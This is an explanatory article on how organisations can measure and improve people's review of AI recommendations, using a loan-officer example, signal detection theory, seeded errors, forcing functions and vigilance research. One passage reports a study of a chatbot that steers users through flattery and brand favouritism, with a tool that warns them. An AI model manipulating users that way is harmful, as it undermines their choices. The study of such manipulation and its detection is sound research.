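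Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the first answer matches the advice, because nobody can tell whether the AI influenced the final answer. That makes sense for studying influence, but the bank also loses money when the officer and the system make the same mistake. It should count those cases too, and a high RSR is no evidence that they are rare. Cabitza and colleagues classify each of the eight combinations of first answer, advice and final answer as beneficial or detrimental. Only two of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this scheme, while ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach and ten used simple counts of overreliance and underreliance.

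Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, using 16 reviews chosen so that the AI was right on half of them. When the AI gave no explanations, RAIR was 30 percent and RSR was 72 percent. The researchers concluded that people were good at recognising wrong advice but relied too little on right advice.

People switched to right advice in 30 percent of the relevant cases (the RAIR) and to wrong advice in 28 percent (100 percent minus the RSR of 72 percent). They mostly kept their first answer, whether or not it was right. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, the figures were 39 and 31 percent. That suggests some ability to tell right advice from wrong, although the rise in RAIR was only borderline significant. Reports of RAIR should compare it with 100 percent minus RSR, because if the two are equal, people are just as likely to switch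 to wrong advice as to right advice.

The two measures can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) reports that explanations containing examples raised RAIR compared with feature-based explanations, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. The estimates are imprecise, but the examples seem to have made people easier to persuade, both when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

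Asking for a first answer is also a cognitive forcing function, so it may change how the officer treats the advice and distort the measurement. A bank that doesn't normally ask for a first answer could ask for one on a random sample of files and check whether officers reject recommendations at the same rate on the other files.

### Discrimination and criterion

A reviewer can catch more errors by getting better at spotting them or by rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory, which dates from the 1950s, measures these two things separately. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposes using it to study how well people detect an AI's errors, including unfair decisions. To study unfair decisions this way, someone first has to choose a standard of fairness.

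In the theory's simplest version, each recommendation makes the officer suspicious to some degree. Her suspicion of right recommendations follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1). Her suspicion of wrong ones follows N(d′,1), so it is higher on average, but the two distributions overlap. She rejects a recommendation when her suspicion exceeds a cut-off, k.

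Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the two averages. At a d′ of 0, she can't tell right advice from wrong at all. The cut-off k is her criterion, and she can lower it without getting any better at telling them apart. The bank can estimate both from the two shares in the third step:

d′ = z(share of wrong advice rejected) − z(share of right advice rejected)

k = −z(share of right advice rejected)

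Here z converts a share into standard deviations, which any spreadsheet can do. The colleague who caught 25 of 50 errors rejected 50 percent of the wrong advice (z = 0) and about 6.7 percent of the right advice (z = −1.5), so her d′ and k are both 1.5. The formula doesn't work when a share is 0 or 100 percent, so researchers usually adjust such a share by half a case, for example by counting 20 catches out of 20 as 19.5.

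Suppose the bank puts her on high alert, and she responds by lowering k to 0.5 while d′ stays the same. The table compares this with the other possibilities in the invented example.

| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 50) | Right advice rejected (of 950) | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows everything | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| d′ = 1.5, k = 1.5 | 25 | about 63 | 91% |
| d′ = 1.5, k = 0.5 (high alert) | about 42 | about 293 | 70% |
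| d′ = 2.5, k = 2 | about 35 | about 22 | 96% |

High alert catches 17 more errors but adds about 230 false rejections, so it is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 13 times as much harm as a false rejection. A manager who looked only at the share of errors caught would see it rise from 50 to 84 percent and call the change a success. An officer with a d′ of 2.5 and a k of 2 catches fewer errors than the one on high alert, but she catches more than the original officer and makes fewer false rejections.

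### Where should the cut-off be?

The best cut-off is the level of suspicion at which following and rejecting have the same expected cost. If p is the share of wrong advice, that happens where

p × (height of the wrong-advice curve at k) × (cost of a miss) = (1 − p) × (height of the right-advice curve at k) × (cost of a false rejection)

At k, the wrong-advice curve is e^(d′k − d′²/2) times as high as the right-advice curve. Substituting this and taking logarithms gives the best cut-off:

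k* = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false rejection / cost of a miss)]

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) calculates the best criterion from how common the target is, d′ and how bad each error is. With 5 percent wrong advice and a d′ of 1.5, k* is about 2.7 if both errors are equally bad. The officer should then reject almost nothing, because right recommendations are so common that most of her suspicions are false alarms. A k of 1.5 is best if a miss is about 6 times as bad as a false rejection, and a k of 0.5 is best if it is about 28 times as bad. A manager who wants officers on high alert should be able to justify a ratio of about that size.

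All this assumes that rejections are final, so rejecting a right recommendation leads to an error. In airport security, by contrast, a suspicious X-ray leads to a second search of the bag, as *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes. If the bank likewise passed each rejected recommendation to a second officer who nearly always got it right, a false rejection would do little harm beyond taking up that officer's time, and a low cut-off could be well worth having. The example also assumes that rejecting a wrong recommendation leads to the right decision. This is true when the only options are "approve" and "decline", but not always on tasks with many possible answers, such as Shaw and Nave's puzzles.

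*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) concludes that a person working with a classification system should use two cut-offs, one for each kind of advice it gives. Wrongly approving a loan may lose the bank the whole $40,000, while wrongly declining one loses only the profit. The system may also make one of these errors more often than the other. The bank should therefore keep separate counts for approvals and declines.

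### When accuracy stays the same

A criterion can shift without any visible change in performance. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. One group worked alone. Three groups received recommendations from a simulated AI that was right 70 percent of the time, and two of those groups also received explanations or ways to explore alternatives. A fifth group could explore the evidence with the AI's help but got no recommendation.

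Accuracy and d′ didn't differ reliably between the groups. But people who received recommendations needed less evidence before they said a theme was present, while the fifth group's criterion was close to that of people working alone. People who knew more about this kind of task had a higher d′, but their criterion was no different. Benk and Miller conclude that experts are as susceptible as novices, which is a broad conclusion to draw from an experiment on members of the public who judged 20 puzzles each.

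Their criterion measures willingness to say that a theme is present, whereas the k in the bank example measures willingness to reject the AI's advice. They call the shift a hidden bias, but the people who worked alone were very reluctant to report a theme, so a lower criterion may have been closer to the best one. We can't tell without knowing how serious each kind of error is. The experiment does show that a bank could introduce a new screen, find accuracy unchanged, and miss that its officers were now making different mistakes.

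### How often to follow the AI, and when

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, point out that the usual case-by-case count of reliance errors can contradict a person's overall performance. When a person with an AI does better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone, this suggests that she followed the AI too rarely. But if most of her remaining errors came from following wrong advice, the case-by-case count classifies her as overreliant.

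Their solution is to separate how often the loan officer follows the AI from whether she follows it in the right cases. Suppose her first answer differs from the system's advice on 100 files, and the system is right on 70 of these and she is right on 30 (the numbers are invented). She follows the system on 70 files, which matches how often it is right, but she had been right on 20 of them. She therefore makes 60 right decisions, compared with 70 if she had always followed the system. Telling her to trust the system more, or to trust it less, would not address the problem, which is that she follows it on the wrong files.

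Guo and colleagues measure this against two reference points. The baseline is the score from always following the AI or always following the person, whichever is higher. The benchmark is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, and always picks the answer more likely to be right. They then calculate what the ideal decision-maker would score if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as the real reviewer does. The reliance loss is the benchmark minus this score, and the discrimination loss is this score minus the reviewer's own. Both are divided by the gap between the benchmark and the baseline. If the files contain enough information to identify the right answer every time, the officer's reliance loss is 0 and her discrimination loss is (100 − 60)/(100 − 70), or about 1.3. The two losses add up to more than 1, which means that she does worse than the baseline.

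Guo and colleagues applied the method to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from an American law school admission test with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they led people to rely too much on the AI. People did follow it somewhat too often, but this lowered their performance very little, and most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues based the ideal decision-maker's score on the same data they tested it on, which can make the score too high and so exaggerate the discrimination loss. They reached the same conclusions with a more cautious estimate.

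In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from adding their answers to the AI's. More attention can't make human review useful when people have so little to contribute. A bank in this position should ask whether its officers have any information about applicants that the scoring system lacks.

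### Seeded errors

A seeded error is a recommendation that the bank knows is wrong and places among real ones to see whether reviewers catch it. For example, the bank might take an application that several senior officers independently agreed to approve, and show it to a reviewer with the recommendation "decline".

If the catch rate is around 50 percent, the bank needs about 96 seeded errors to estimate it to within 10 percentage points with 95 percent confidence, because 1.96² × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.1² ≈ 96. With 20 errors, the margin is about 22 points. If the AI is wrong on 5 percent of files, finding 96 natural errors would mean establishing the right answer on about 1,920 files. Measuring a change takes more errors. With 96 before and 96 after, the margin on the difference is about 14 points, so a rise from 50 to 60 percent could easily be chance. These figures also assume that each catch is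 independent, so if only three officers review the 96 errors, the bank will learn more about those three than about the whole department.

Tests of software that checks scientific papers offer useful methods, although their catch rates don't measure how well human reviewers perform. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test with four versions of each paper. One is clean, to measure false alarms. The other three split 12 planted errors, ranging from subtle to blatant, so that no version has an unrealistic number. A bank could likewise include untouched files for which it knows the recommendation is right, and plant errors that vary in how hard they are to spot.

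Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and the best AI system caught 71. But Litvak didn't measure false alarms, so a system could have scored well by objecting to nearly everything. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had created by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. A bank that tests its officers only with false statements therefore wouldn't learn whether they notice omissions, such as a summary that leaves out the bakery's profitable second shop.

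A reviewer's catch rate also depends on how much checking the test allows. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI reviewer checked short financial briefs that contained either no error or one wrong figure. It caught a third of the errors when it was allowed one lookup in the companies' accounts, and all of them when it was allowed nine. Seeded errors should appear in officers' normal workload, because a catch rate measured in a quiet training session is a poor guide to how many errors they will catch when they are busy.

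Seeding errors to test reviewers can itself change how they decide. Many airports project images of fictional weapons and bombs onto X-rays of real luggage. According to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, they do this partly to measure screeners' performance, but also to give them feedback and make threats appear more often, because screeners become less inclined to report a threat when threats are rare. Seeding errors to keep reviewers attentive is a separate purpose from measuring how many errors they catch, and it can distort that measurement.

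In the invented example, adding about 56 seeded errors to the 1,000 recommendations would double the share of wrong advice to 10 percent. With a d′ of 1.5, the best cut-off would fall by about 0.5. If the officer noticed and lowered her cut-off from 1.5 to 1.0, she would catch 69 percent of errors during the test, but only 50 percent after it ended and she returned to her old cut-off. Spreading 96 seeded errors over 9,600 recommendations would lower the best cut-off by only about 0.12.

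If every seeded file has a round loan amount or arrives on a Monday, officers will learn to spot the tests, and the bank will overestimate how well they catch real errors. Closed files with the names changed are safest for applicants, because nobody's loan depends on the answer, but an officer may remember them or notice that the dates are old. Live files look more natural, but the bank has to correct any wrong decision before a creditworthy applicant gets a refusal letter.

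## Making people think before they accept

A bank that counts missed errors and false rejections separately can test whether a change to its officers' screens helps. The change that follows most directly from dual-process theory is a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts quick acceptance as the officer decides. Unlike a reminder to be careful, which she can ignore, it requires her to at least pause or click before continuing.

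The idea comes from medicine. Doctors often misdiagnose patients because they put the information together badly, even when they have the knowledge they need. One remedy is to teach them about such mistakes in advance. In 2003, the physician Pat Croskerry wrote about another, cognitive forcing, which requires doctors to take extra steps during the diagnosis itself, such as going through a checklist, taking a "diagnostic time-out" or ruling out an alternative. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites studies in which such steps improved diagnosis more than teaching did. It also reports the first direct test of whether similar steps reduce overreliance on AI advice.

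### Four ways to interrupt a reviewer

Forcing functions for AI advice take several forms:

- **Answer first.** The loan officer records her own decision on the bakery before she sees the recommendation. This guards against anchoring, in which the first answer a person meets pulls her judgment towards it. If she and the system disagree, she also has the kind of conflict that starts System 2 in the three-stage model.
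- **Wait.** The screen withholds the recommendation for, say, 30 seconds. The hope is that she will form a view in the meantime and check the advice against it.
- **Ask for the advice.** She sees the recommendation only if she clicks a button. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) connects this option with reactance, which is people's resistance to advice that others press on them.
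- **Question the plan.** Some AI systems set out the steps they intend to take. She has to answer a question about those steps before she can accept the work.

These steps require very different amounts of thought. An officer can look out of the window during a 30-second wait, but she has to at least glance at the file before she can record a decision on the bakery.

Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest viewing forcing functions as changes to the cost of thinking, which corresponds to c, the cost of checking, in the earlier formula. An officer who has already worked through the bakery's accounts to reach her own answer has done most of the checking, so the remaining c is small. If she was only made to wait, and spent the time looking out of the window, c is as high as before. On this reasoning, answering first should work better than waiting.

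### Meals with a missing ingredient

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 people online. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates and a similar flavour. The researchers analysed the results of 199 people and excluded most of the others for repeatedly choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate.

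A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. When it was wrong, it had missed the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and suggested replacing the one with the second most, which contained few. Anyone who compared the AI's list of ingredients with the photograph could have noticed the omission.

Some participants worked without the AI. Others saw its advice immediately, with plain explanations estimating how many carbohydrates each replacement would save and how similar it would taste. In one version, the AI also stated its confidence when it was unsure. In the forcing conditions, people saw the same advice and explanations, but only after they had answered, waited 30 seconds or clicked to request them. Each person worked under two conditions, with 12 scored meals in each, and the AI was wrong on three of every 12.

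| | No AI | Plain explanations | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was right (arithmetic) | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |

The first three rows are averages from a statistical model that adjusts for differences between participants. The last row follows from those averages and the fact that the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals. For plain explanations, it is (0.56 − 0.25 × 0.08) / 0.75 = 0.72, and for forcing it is (0.57 − 0.25 × 0.27) / 0.75 = 0.67.

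Forcing people to think first helped when the AI was wrong. They found the right ingredient more than three times as often as they did with plain explanations. In both conditions, about a quarter made some other mistake, so people who stopped following the wrong advice mostly found the right answer instead. But people who were forced to think first still did much worse than people who had never seen the wrong advice.

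Over all the meals, forcing made no difference to accuracy. Judging from the arithmetic, people seem to have followed less of the AI's right advice, which cancelled out most of the gain. Vasconcelos and colleagues also say that forcing reduced reliance on right advice in this experiment. The simulated AI alone would have been 75 percent accurate, better than every group.

The result is weaker on a stricter score that required both the right ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised this score from 3 to 9 percent. But the share of people who followed both parts of the AI's wrong advice fell only from 30 to 26 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

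Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so answering first didn't show the advantage we would expect from the argument about effort. But they split the participants between the three designs, which left less data on each, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference.

### Better judgment or more suspicion?

A forcing step might lead people to follow wrong advice less often simply because it makes them suspicious of all advice. The figures from the meal experiment allow a rough test of this.

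With plain explanations, people rejected 36 percent of the wrong advice and about 28 percent of the right advice, which gives a d′ of about 0.2. With forcing, they rejected 52 percent and about 33 percent, which gives a d′ of about 0.5. If forcing had only lowered their criterion, rejecting 52 percent of the wrong advice would have meant rejecting about 43 percent of the right advice. The actual figure seems to have been 10 points lower, so discrimination probably improved.

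This is encouraging but far from conclusive. The calculation combines several averages, and their combined margins of error are wide enough that the improvement could be due to chance. A d′ of 0.5 is also poor. The officer who caught half of the errors in the invented bank example had a d′ of 1.5.

### Who gains and who objects

Buçinca and colleagues also gave participants four questions from the need for cognition scale and divided the participants into a high-scoring half and a low-scoring half. They concluded that forcing mostly benefited people who enjoy effortful thinking. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* cites earlier findings of this kind as a reason to consider need for cognition when deciding what support to give each person.

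The evidence for such a gap is mixed. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised correct detection of the ingredient from 8 to 29 percent in the high half and from 9 to 26 percent in the low half. Both gains were significant and similar in size. On the stricter score, the high half improved significantly, from 2 to 11 percent, while the low half's gain, from 3 to 6 percent, was not significant. But a significant gain in only one half doesn't show that the halves differ. Showing that requires a test of the difference between the gains, which Buçinca and colleagues don't report.

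The arithmetic from the previous table can be repeated for each half:

| Need for cognition and condition | Followed right advice (arithmetic) | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| High, plain explanations | about 85% | 77% |
| High, forcing | about 81% | 57% |
| Low, plain explanations | about 57% | 50% |
| Low, forcing | about 50% | 37% |

In the high half, forcing widened the gap between how often people followed right and wrong advice from about 8 to 24 points. In the low half, the gap grew only from about 7 to 13 points, because people followed less of both kinds of advice. Forcing may have made the high half more discerning and the low half mainly more reluctant to follow the AI, but the groups are too small to be sure.

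With plain explanations, the half of participants who enjoy thinking more followed more wrong advice than the other half. The other half made more mistakes of their own and weren't better at catching the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, 38 percent of their answers were wrong in a way the AI hadn't suggested, compared with 16 percent for those who enjoy thinking more.

On a five-point scale, participants rated the forcing functions as more complex than plain explanations (2.95 against 2.64), but their ratings of task difficulty, trust in the AI and desire to use the system did not differ significantly. They liked both kinds of AI help better than working alone. These average ratings are less negative than Buçinca's remark, reported in Communications of the ACM, that participants disliked the forcing functions.

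Buçinca and colleagues inferred a trade-off between a design's effectiveness and its popularity, partly from correlations. When the AI was wrong, people who trusted and liked the system less tended to perform better. But noticing the system's errors could have both improved their performance and given them good reason to trust it less.

In the high half, forcing significantly lowered trust and the wish to use the system, while the low half's ratings hardly changed. A bank that judged a forcing step by its officers' complaints might therefore drop it because of objections from the people who gained the most. Riva expects professionals in fields such as medicine and law to tolerate more friction than consumers, who tend to abandon demanding systems. Participants in a 15-minute online experiment couldn't abandon the system for another one, so we can't tell from their ratings whether officers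 would look for a way round it.

### Questions about the AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions that come closer to asking people what might be wrong with the advice, which none of the three designs in the meal experiment did. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Everyone saw the same AI-generated plan and draft for each task. In three tasks, the researchers had planted an error in the plan, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft.

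Participants rated how ready the work was, went through the forcing step for their group, rated the work again and wrote feedback. The researchers then judged whether the feedback had identified the error or correctly found none. There were four groups:

- The assumptions group chose at least one step of the plan and said what the AI had assumed in choosing it.
- The "what if" group chose the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed.
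- The combined group answered both questions.
- The control group clicked a button to proceed.

The assumptions group gave more accurate feedback than the "what if" group and overrelied less on the AI, and both differences remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But none of the three forcing groups differed reliably from the control group in accuracy, overreliance or underreliance. The only significant difference from the control group after correction was that the assumptions group changed their ratings of the work more often, which shows that they reconsidered but not that they reached a better judgment. This difference was not significant in a second analysis that allowed for differences between participants and tasks.

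Ghosh and colleagues describe the assumptions question as the most effective way to reduce overreliance. Their results support this only when compared with the "what if" question, which led to slightly lower accuracy than the control condition. Asking both questions was no better than asking one, although people rated the combination as more helpful than either alone.

The second analysis also conflicts with the raw results. The assumptions group was the most accurate in the raw results, but the statistical model gives it less than half the control group's odds of accurate feedback. The model also reverses the raw finding that people were less accurate on tasks with errors. These two reversals suggest that someone may have coded the outcome backwards, so that the model predicted inaccurate feedback. If so, the model would support the assumptions question over the control condition. Ghosh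 and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, so it is safest to treat the benefit over no forcing as unproven.

There is also more than one possible reason the assumptions question beat the "what if" question. Ghosh and colleagues think that finding assumptions suits reviewing a plan because it takes less effort than imagining how a change would affect all the later steps. But the assumptions group also had more help, because an AI model had written possible assumptions for each step. Participants could choose from these or write their own, while the "what if" questions came from a general template. Reading a suggested assumption behind a faulty step might reveal the fault without much thought.

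In separate interviews with 12 people, participants often went back to the source documents when asked either question, including documents they had barely looked at before. Going back to the documents may matter more than the exact wording of the question. An officer who has to say what the scoring system assumed about the bakery's income may open the accounts to find out, and then notice that the second shop is missing.

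### What answering first can and can't do

Hussein Keke and colleagues reported a large benefit from letting people answer before consulting ChatGPT. They gave 130 people the bat-and-ball problem and the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about whether to switch doors in a game show. People without help got 33 percent right, those who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49 percent, and those who could answer first got 67 percent. The first answer was optional, but almost everybody gave one.

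But ChatGPT was always right, and people who answered first consulted it about twice as often, with an average of 1.33 prompts each compared with 0.63. Their first answers were right only 38 percent of the time, so the gain came after they had access to the AI. With a chatbot as unreliable as Shaw and Nave's, answering first might even have increased overreliance and led to more mistakes.

The comparison between the two ChatGPT groups is also less certain than it looks. Each person had only two puzzles, so the only possible scores were 0, 50 and 100 percent. The difference was significant at p = 0.029, but Hussein Keke and colleagues used a method that doesn't correct for multiple comparisons. Multiplying the p-value by three, a simple and cautious correction, gives 0.087, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance.

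The results were less favourable in the hotel-review experiment by Schemmer and colleagues. Everyone answered before seeing the advice, and people mostly kept their answer whether or not it was right, which looks more like attachment than good judgment. But no group saw the advice immediately, so we can't tell how much of this attachment came from answering first.

Such attachment could be expensive for a bank. Suppose that the scoring system is right on 95 percent of 1,000 files, that the officer is right on 80 percent, and that their mistakes are unrelated. Each decision is either "approve" or "decline", so whenever the two disagree, one of them is right.

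| Among 1,000 files | Officer's first answer is right | Officer's first answer is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System is right | 760: both right | 190: she should switch |
| System is wrong | 40: she should keep her answer | 10: both make the same mistake |

The officer disagrees with the system on 230 files, and the system is right on 190 of them. If she always keeps her first answer, she catches 40 errors but rejects 190 correct recommendations. Answering first can therefore help only if she examines the disagreements and can tell which ones are the system's errors.

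It does not expose the 10 files on which she and the system make the same mistake, and it may even make her more confident about them. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that when an AI's recommendations about how to prioritise patients agreed with psychologists' own judgment, the psychologists trusted them more and accepted them more readily. If officers and the scoring system learned from the same past decisions, they may share many more than 10 mistakes.

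### Where forcing failed

*Out with AI, in with the psychiatrist* noted that the effect of forcing on psychiatric decisions was unexplored. Vejandla and colleagues (2026) then tested forcing on decisions about the risk of violence in mental health emergencies, with 373 participants and an AI that gave biased recommendations. In *AI Watchdog*, Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026) reported that three forcing steps failed to reduce the bias that came from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

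A plausible explanation is that bias against a group may be invisible in any one case. In the meal experiment, the missing ingredient was visible in the photograph. But suppose a scoring system declines slightly too many businesses in one part of town. Each refusal may have a reasonable justification, such as low cash reserves, and an officer who thinks hard about a single file will find nothing wrong. To detect the bias, she would have to compare the file with similar ones from elsewhere.

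Changing what the AI displays can help with this kind of error, as an earlier experiment on a related decision shows. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical or police help to someone in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI advice. When a biased system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. When the system only flagged information about the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. Removing the recommendation was enough because these people could evidently make fair decisions by themselves.

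Poonsiriwong and colleagues also found no clear benefit from forcing. They built a tool that monitors a conversation with a chatbot and warns the user about manipulation, such as flattery or favouring a brand. They assigned 150 people to five groups and had them plan a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that steered them towards particular choices. People without the tool followed 71.7 percent of the steered recommendations. Warnings at the moment of manipulation lowered this to 53.7 percent. When people also had to write a response to the warning, the figure was 63.0 percent, which didn't differ significantly from either of the other two figures.

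With only 30 people in each group, this doesn't show that the written response did harm, but it does suggest that a more demanding intervention isn't necessarily more effective. The researchers measured compliance only with steered recommendations, so we can't tell whether the successful warnings helped people spot those recommendations or made them wary of the chatbot in general.

### When is a forcing step worth it?

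Forcing can help a reviewer tell right advice from wrong if she can find the error once she looks for it. The participants in the meal experiment could see what the AI had overlooked, and almost half of them could find the right ingredient unaided on the meals that the AI got wrong. An officer is in a similar position if the bakery's accounts are in the file and she knows how to read them. If the file contains only the system's own summary, or if her judgment is much worse than the system's, the extra time to think doesn't give her a useful basis for judging the advice. She may then reject more wrong advice only by also rejecting more right advice.

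Even when discrimination improves, the result can be a poor bargain for a bank with an accurate system. In the meal experiment, forcing reduced the share of wrong advice that people followed by 16 points and the share of right advice by about 5 points. Suppose it had the same effect on loan officers who review 1,000 recommendations:

| Share of advice that is wrong | Extra errors caught | Extra right advice rejected |
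|---|---|---|
| 25%, as in the experiment | 40 | about 38 |
| 5% | 8 | about 48 |

If 25 percent of the AI's recommendations are wrong, the forcing step catches about as many extra errors as it adds false rejections. If 5 percent are wrong, it is worthwhile only if a missed error costs at least six times as much as a false rejection. The 5-point loss is an uncertain estimate and the true loss could be zero, so the bank should measure it with its own officers. It could add the forcing step to a random half of the files, plant errors in both halves, and compare how much wrong and right advice the officers reject in each.

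The bank also has to pay for the time. A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 files adds more than eight hours of work, and having officers reach their own decision on every file could take far longer. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using the most effective forcing functions on only a small fraction of cases, where they are predicted to improve the decision substantially.

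## Why reviewers cannot stay on high alert

Forcing steps take time, so a bank might prefer to tell its loan officers to give every recommendation their full attention. This is a high-alert intervention, which asks reviewers to be more attentive in all cases. Research on people who watch for rare events suggests that officers couldn't keep this up for long.

### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British radar operators flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had every reason to care, yet they missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Mackworth designed the Clock Test, which Shalev describes in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. People watched a six-inch pointer move round in regular steps and had to report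 its occasional double jumps.

*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter written with tank crews in mind, reports that accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour of a two-hour session and more slowly after that. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, the decline was complete after 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it occurred in the first 15.

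Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that Mackworth could reduce or even eliminate the decrement with a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. The experiments are old and the task hardly resembles reading a loan file, but that urging was much like the order the bank wants to give.

### What gets worse?

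People may detect fewer signals because they are worse at discriminating signals from noise (a lower d′) or because they need to be surer before they report a signal (a higher criterion). Researchers have argued about this since the early 1960s. Swets reviewed about 30 studies in 1977 and found that the criterion consistently rose over time, while d′ usually held steady. But when See and colleagues analyzed 138 experimental conditions in 1995, they found that discrimination had declined in the great majority of them.

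Part of the trouble is that people in these experiments rarely report a signal that isn't there. A higher criterion can't reduce these false alarms much further, but it still reduces correct detections, which looks like a loss of discrimination. Thomson and colleagues (2016) asked people to spot words for four-legged animals and mixed in the names of other creatures to produce more false alarms. When they compared the targets only with these lookalikes, the criterion still rose but discrimination didn't fall.

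People may also stop looking, and a bank could easily misread this. Suppose the officer from the earlier example, whose d′ and k are both 1.5, stops reading half of the files and follows the recommendation on those. She now rejects 25 percent of the wrong advice and about 3.3 percent of the right advice, which gives a d′ of about 1.2 and a k of about 1.8. She seems to have become less skilled and more reluctant to reject, but she is as good as before on the files she reads, so training her to spot errors wouldn't solve the problem.

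McCarley and Yamani (2021) used a method that can separate these causes and found lower discrimination, a higher criterion and more lapses. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that later studies with the same method found only the higher criterion and the lapses.

### Hard work, boredom or better things to do

Watching for rare events is hard mental work, even though it looks easy. In *Vigilance Requires Hard Mental Work and Is Stressful*, Warm, Parasuraman and Matthews (2008) reviewed the evidence that people don't just doze off. People rate the workload of such tasks as high, and the tasks leave them less engaged and more distressed, especially when the signals are hard to detect. Ultrasound measurements of blood flow in the brain also show changes linked to the fall in performance. *Effects of sensory modality and task duration on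 performance, workload, and stress* (2004) reports milder effects in a 40-minute task. Overall workload ratings were only in the middle of the scale, but frustration rose steadily during the task and people became more stressed.

Warm and colleagues explain the decrement by arguing that sustained attention uses up a limited mental resource that people need rest to restore. Grier et al. (2003) also attribute missed signals to shrinking resources rather than falling arousal. The decrement is often steeper when the task is harder or people are short of sleep, which supports this explanation.

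But there is also evidence that the problem is boredom. People report more off-task thoughts as a session goes on, and they sometimes do better when the task becomes more varied or demanding, as Hemmerich and colleagues point out. That is hard to explain if they are already overworked.

Newer theories treat the decline as a change in priorities. According to the opportunity-cost account, people weigh the value of continuing to watch against other uses of their attention, often without being aware of it, and the alternatives come to seem more worthwhile over time. This is close to the view that overreliance is a choice. According to the resource-control account, the mind wanders by default and people gradually lose control over their attention. *A vigilance decrement comes along with an executive control decrement* (2022) found that this control declines along with vigilance, although Hemmerich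 and colleagues describe the correlation as fairly small.

Robison, Flores and Rudd (2026) tested the depletion account against the accounts based on priorities in *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement*. Telling people how well they are doing doesn't give them any rest, so if attention runs out like fuel, feedback might raise performance throughout the session but shouldn't slow the decline.

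In the first experiment, 595 students watched characters flash up for a twenty-fifth of a second each, and pressed a key for a 0 but not for a D or a backward D. Everyone had a ten-second pause after each of the five blocks, and about half learned their accuracy during these pauses. Over nine minutes, students' ability to tell the 0s from the other characters fell considerably without feedback but hardly at all with it, partly because the feedback group improved after the first block. In an 18-minute version with 99 students, feedback reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it.

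In the third experiment, with 281 students at another university, feedback made no difference. These students were better at the task overall, and Robison and colleagues suspect that differences between the samples explain the result. Simple depletion can't explain the first two experiments, but given the third, a bank shouldn't rely on feedback to keep its officers alert. The evidence on monetary rewards is also mixed. *Anticipation of Monetary Reward Can Attenuate the Vigilance Decrement* reports a benefit, while Hemmerich and colleagues cite work in which rewards helped only briefly.

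Klein and Feltmate doubt that one explanation covers every case, and they're probably right. The remedy also depends on the explanation, since rest should help with depletion and variety with boredom. But none of the explanations gives much reason to expect that an order to concentrate will work for long, unless it also changes what the officer gains by concentrating.

### Does willpower run out?

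Ego depletion, which is easy to confuse with depletion of attention, is the idea that willpower is a general supply that any act of self-control uses up. Roy Baumeister and colleagues popularized it in 1998 with an experiment in which people who had to eat radishes and resist chocolate gave up sooner on an impossible puzzle. Kahneman relied on such findings in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, where he described self-control and mental effort as drawing on a shared supply of energy.

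Two large replications then each found an average effect close to zero. Hagger and colleagues (2016) tested more than 2,000 participants across 23 laboratories, and Vohs and colleagues (2021) tested more than 3,500 across 36.

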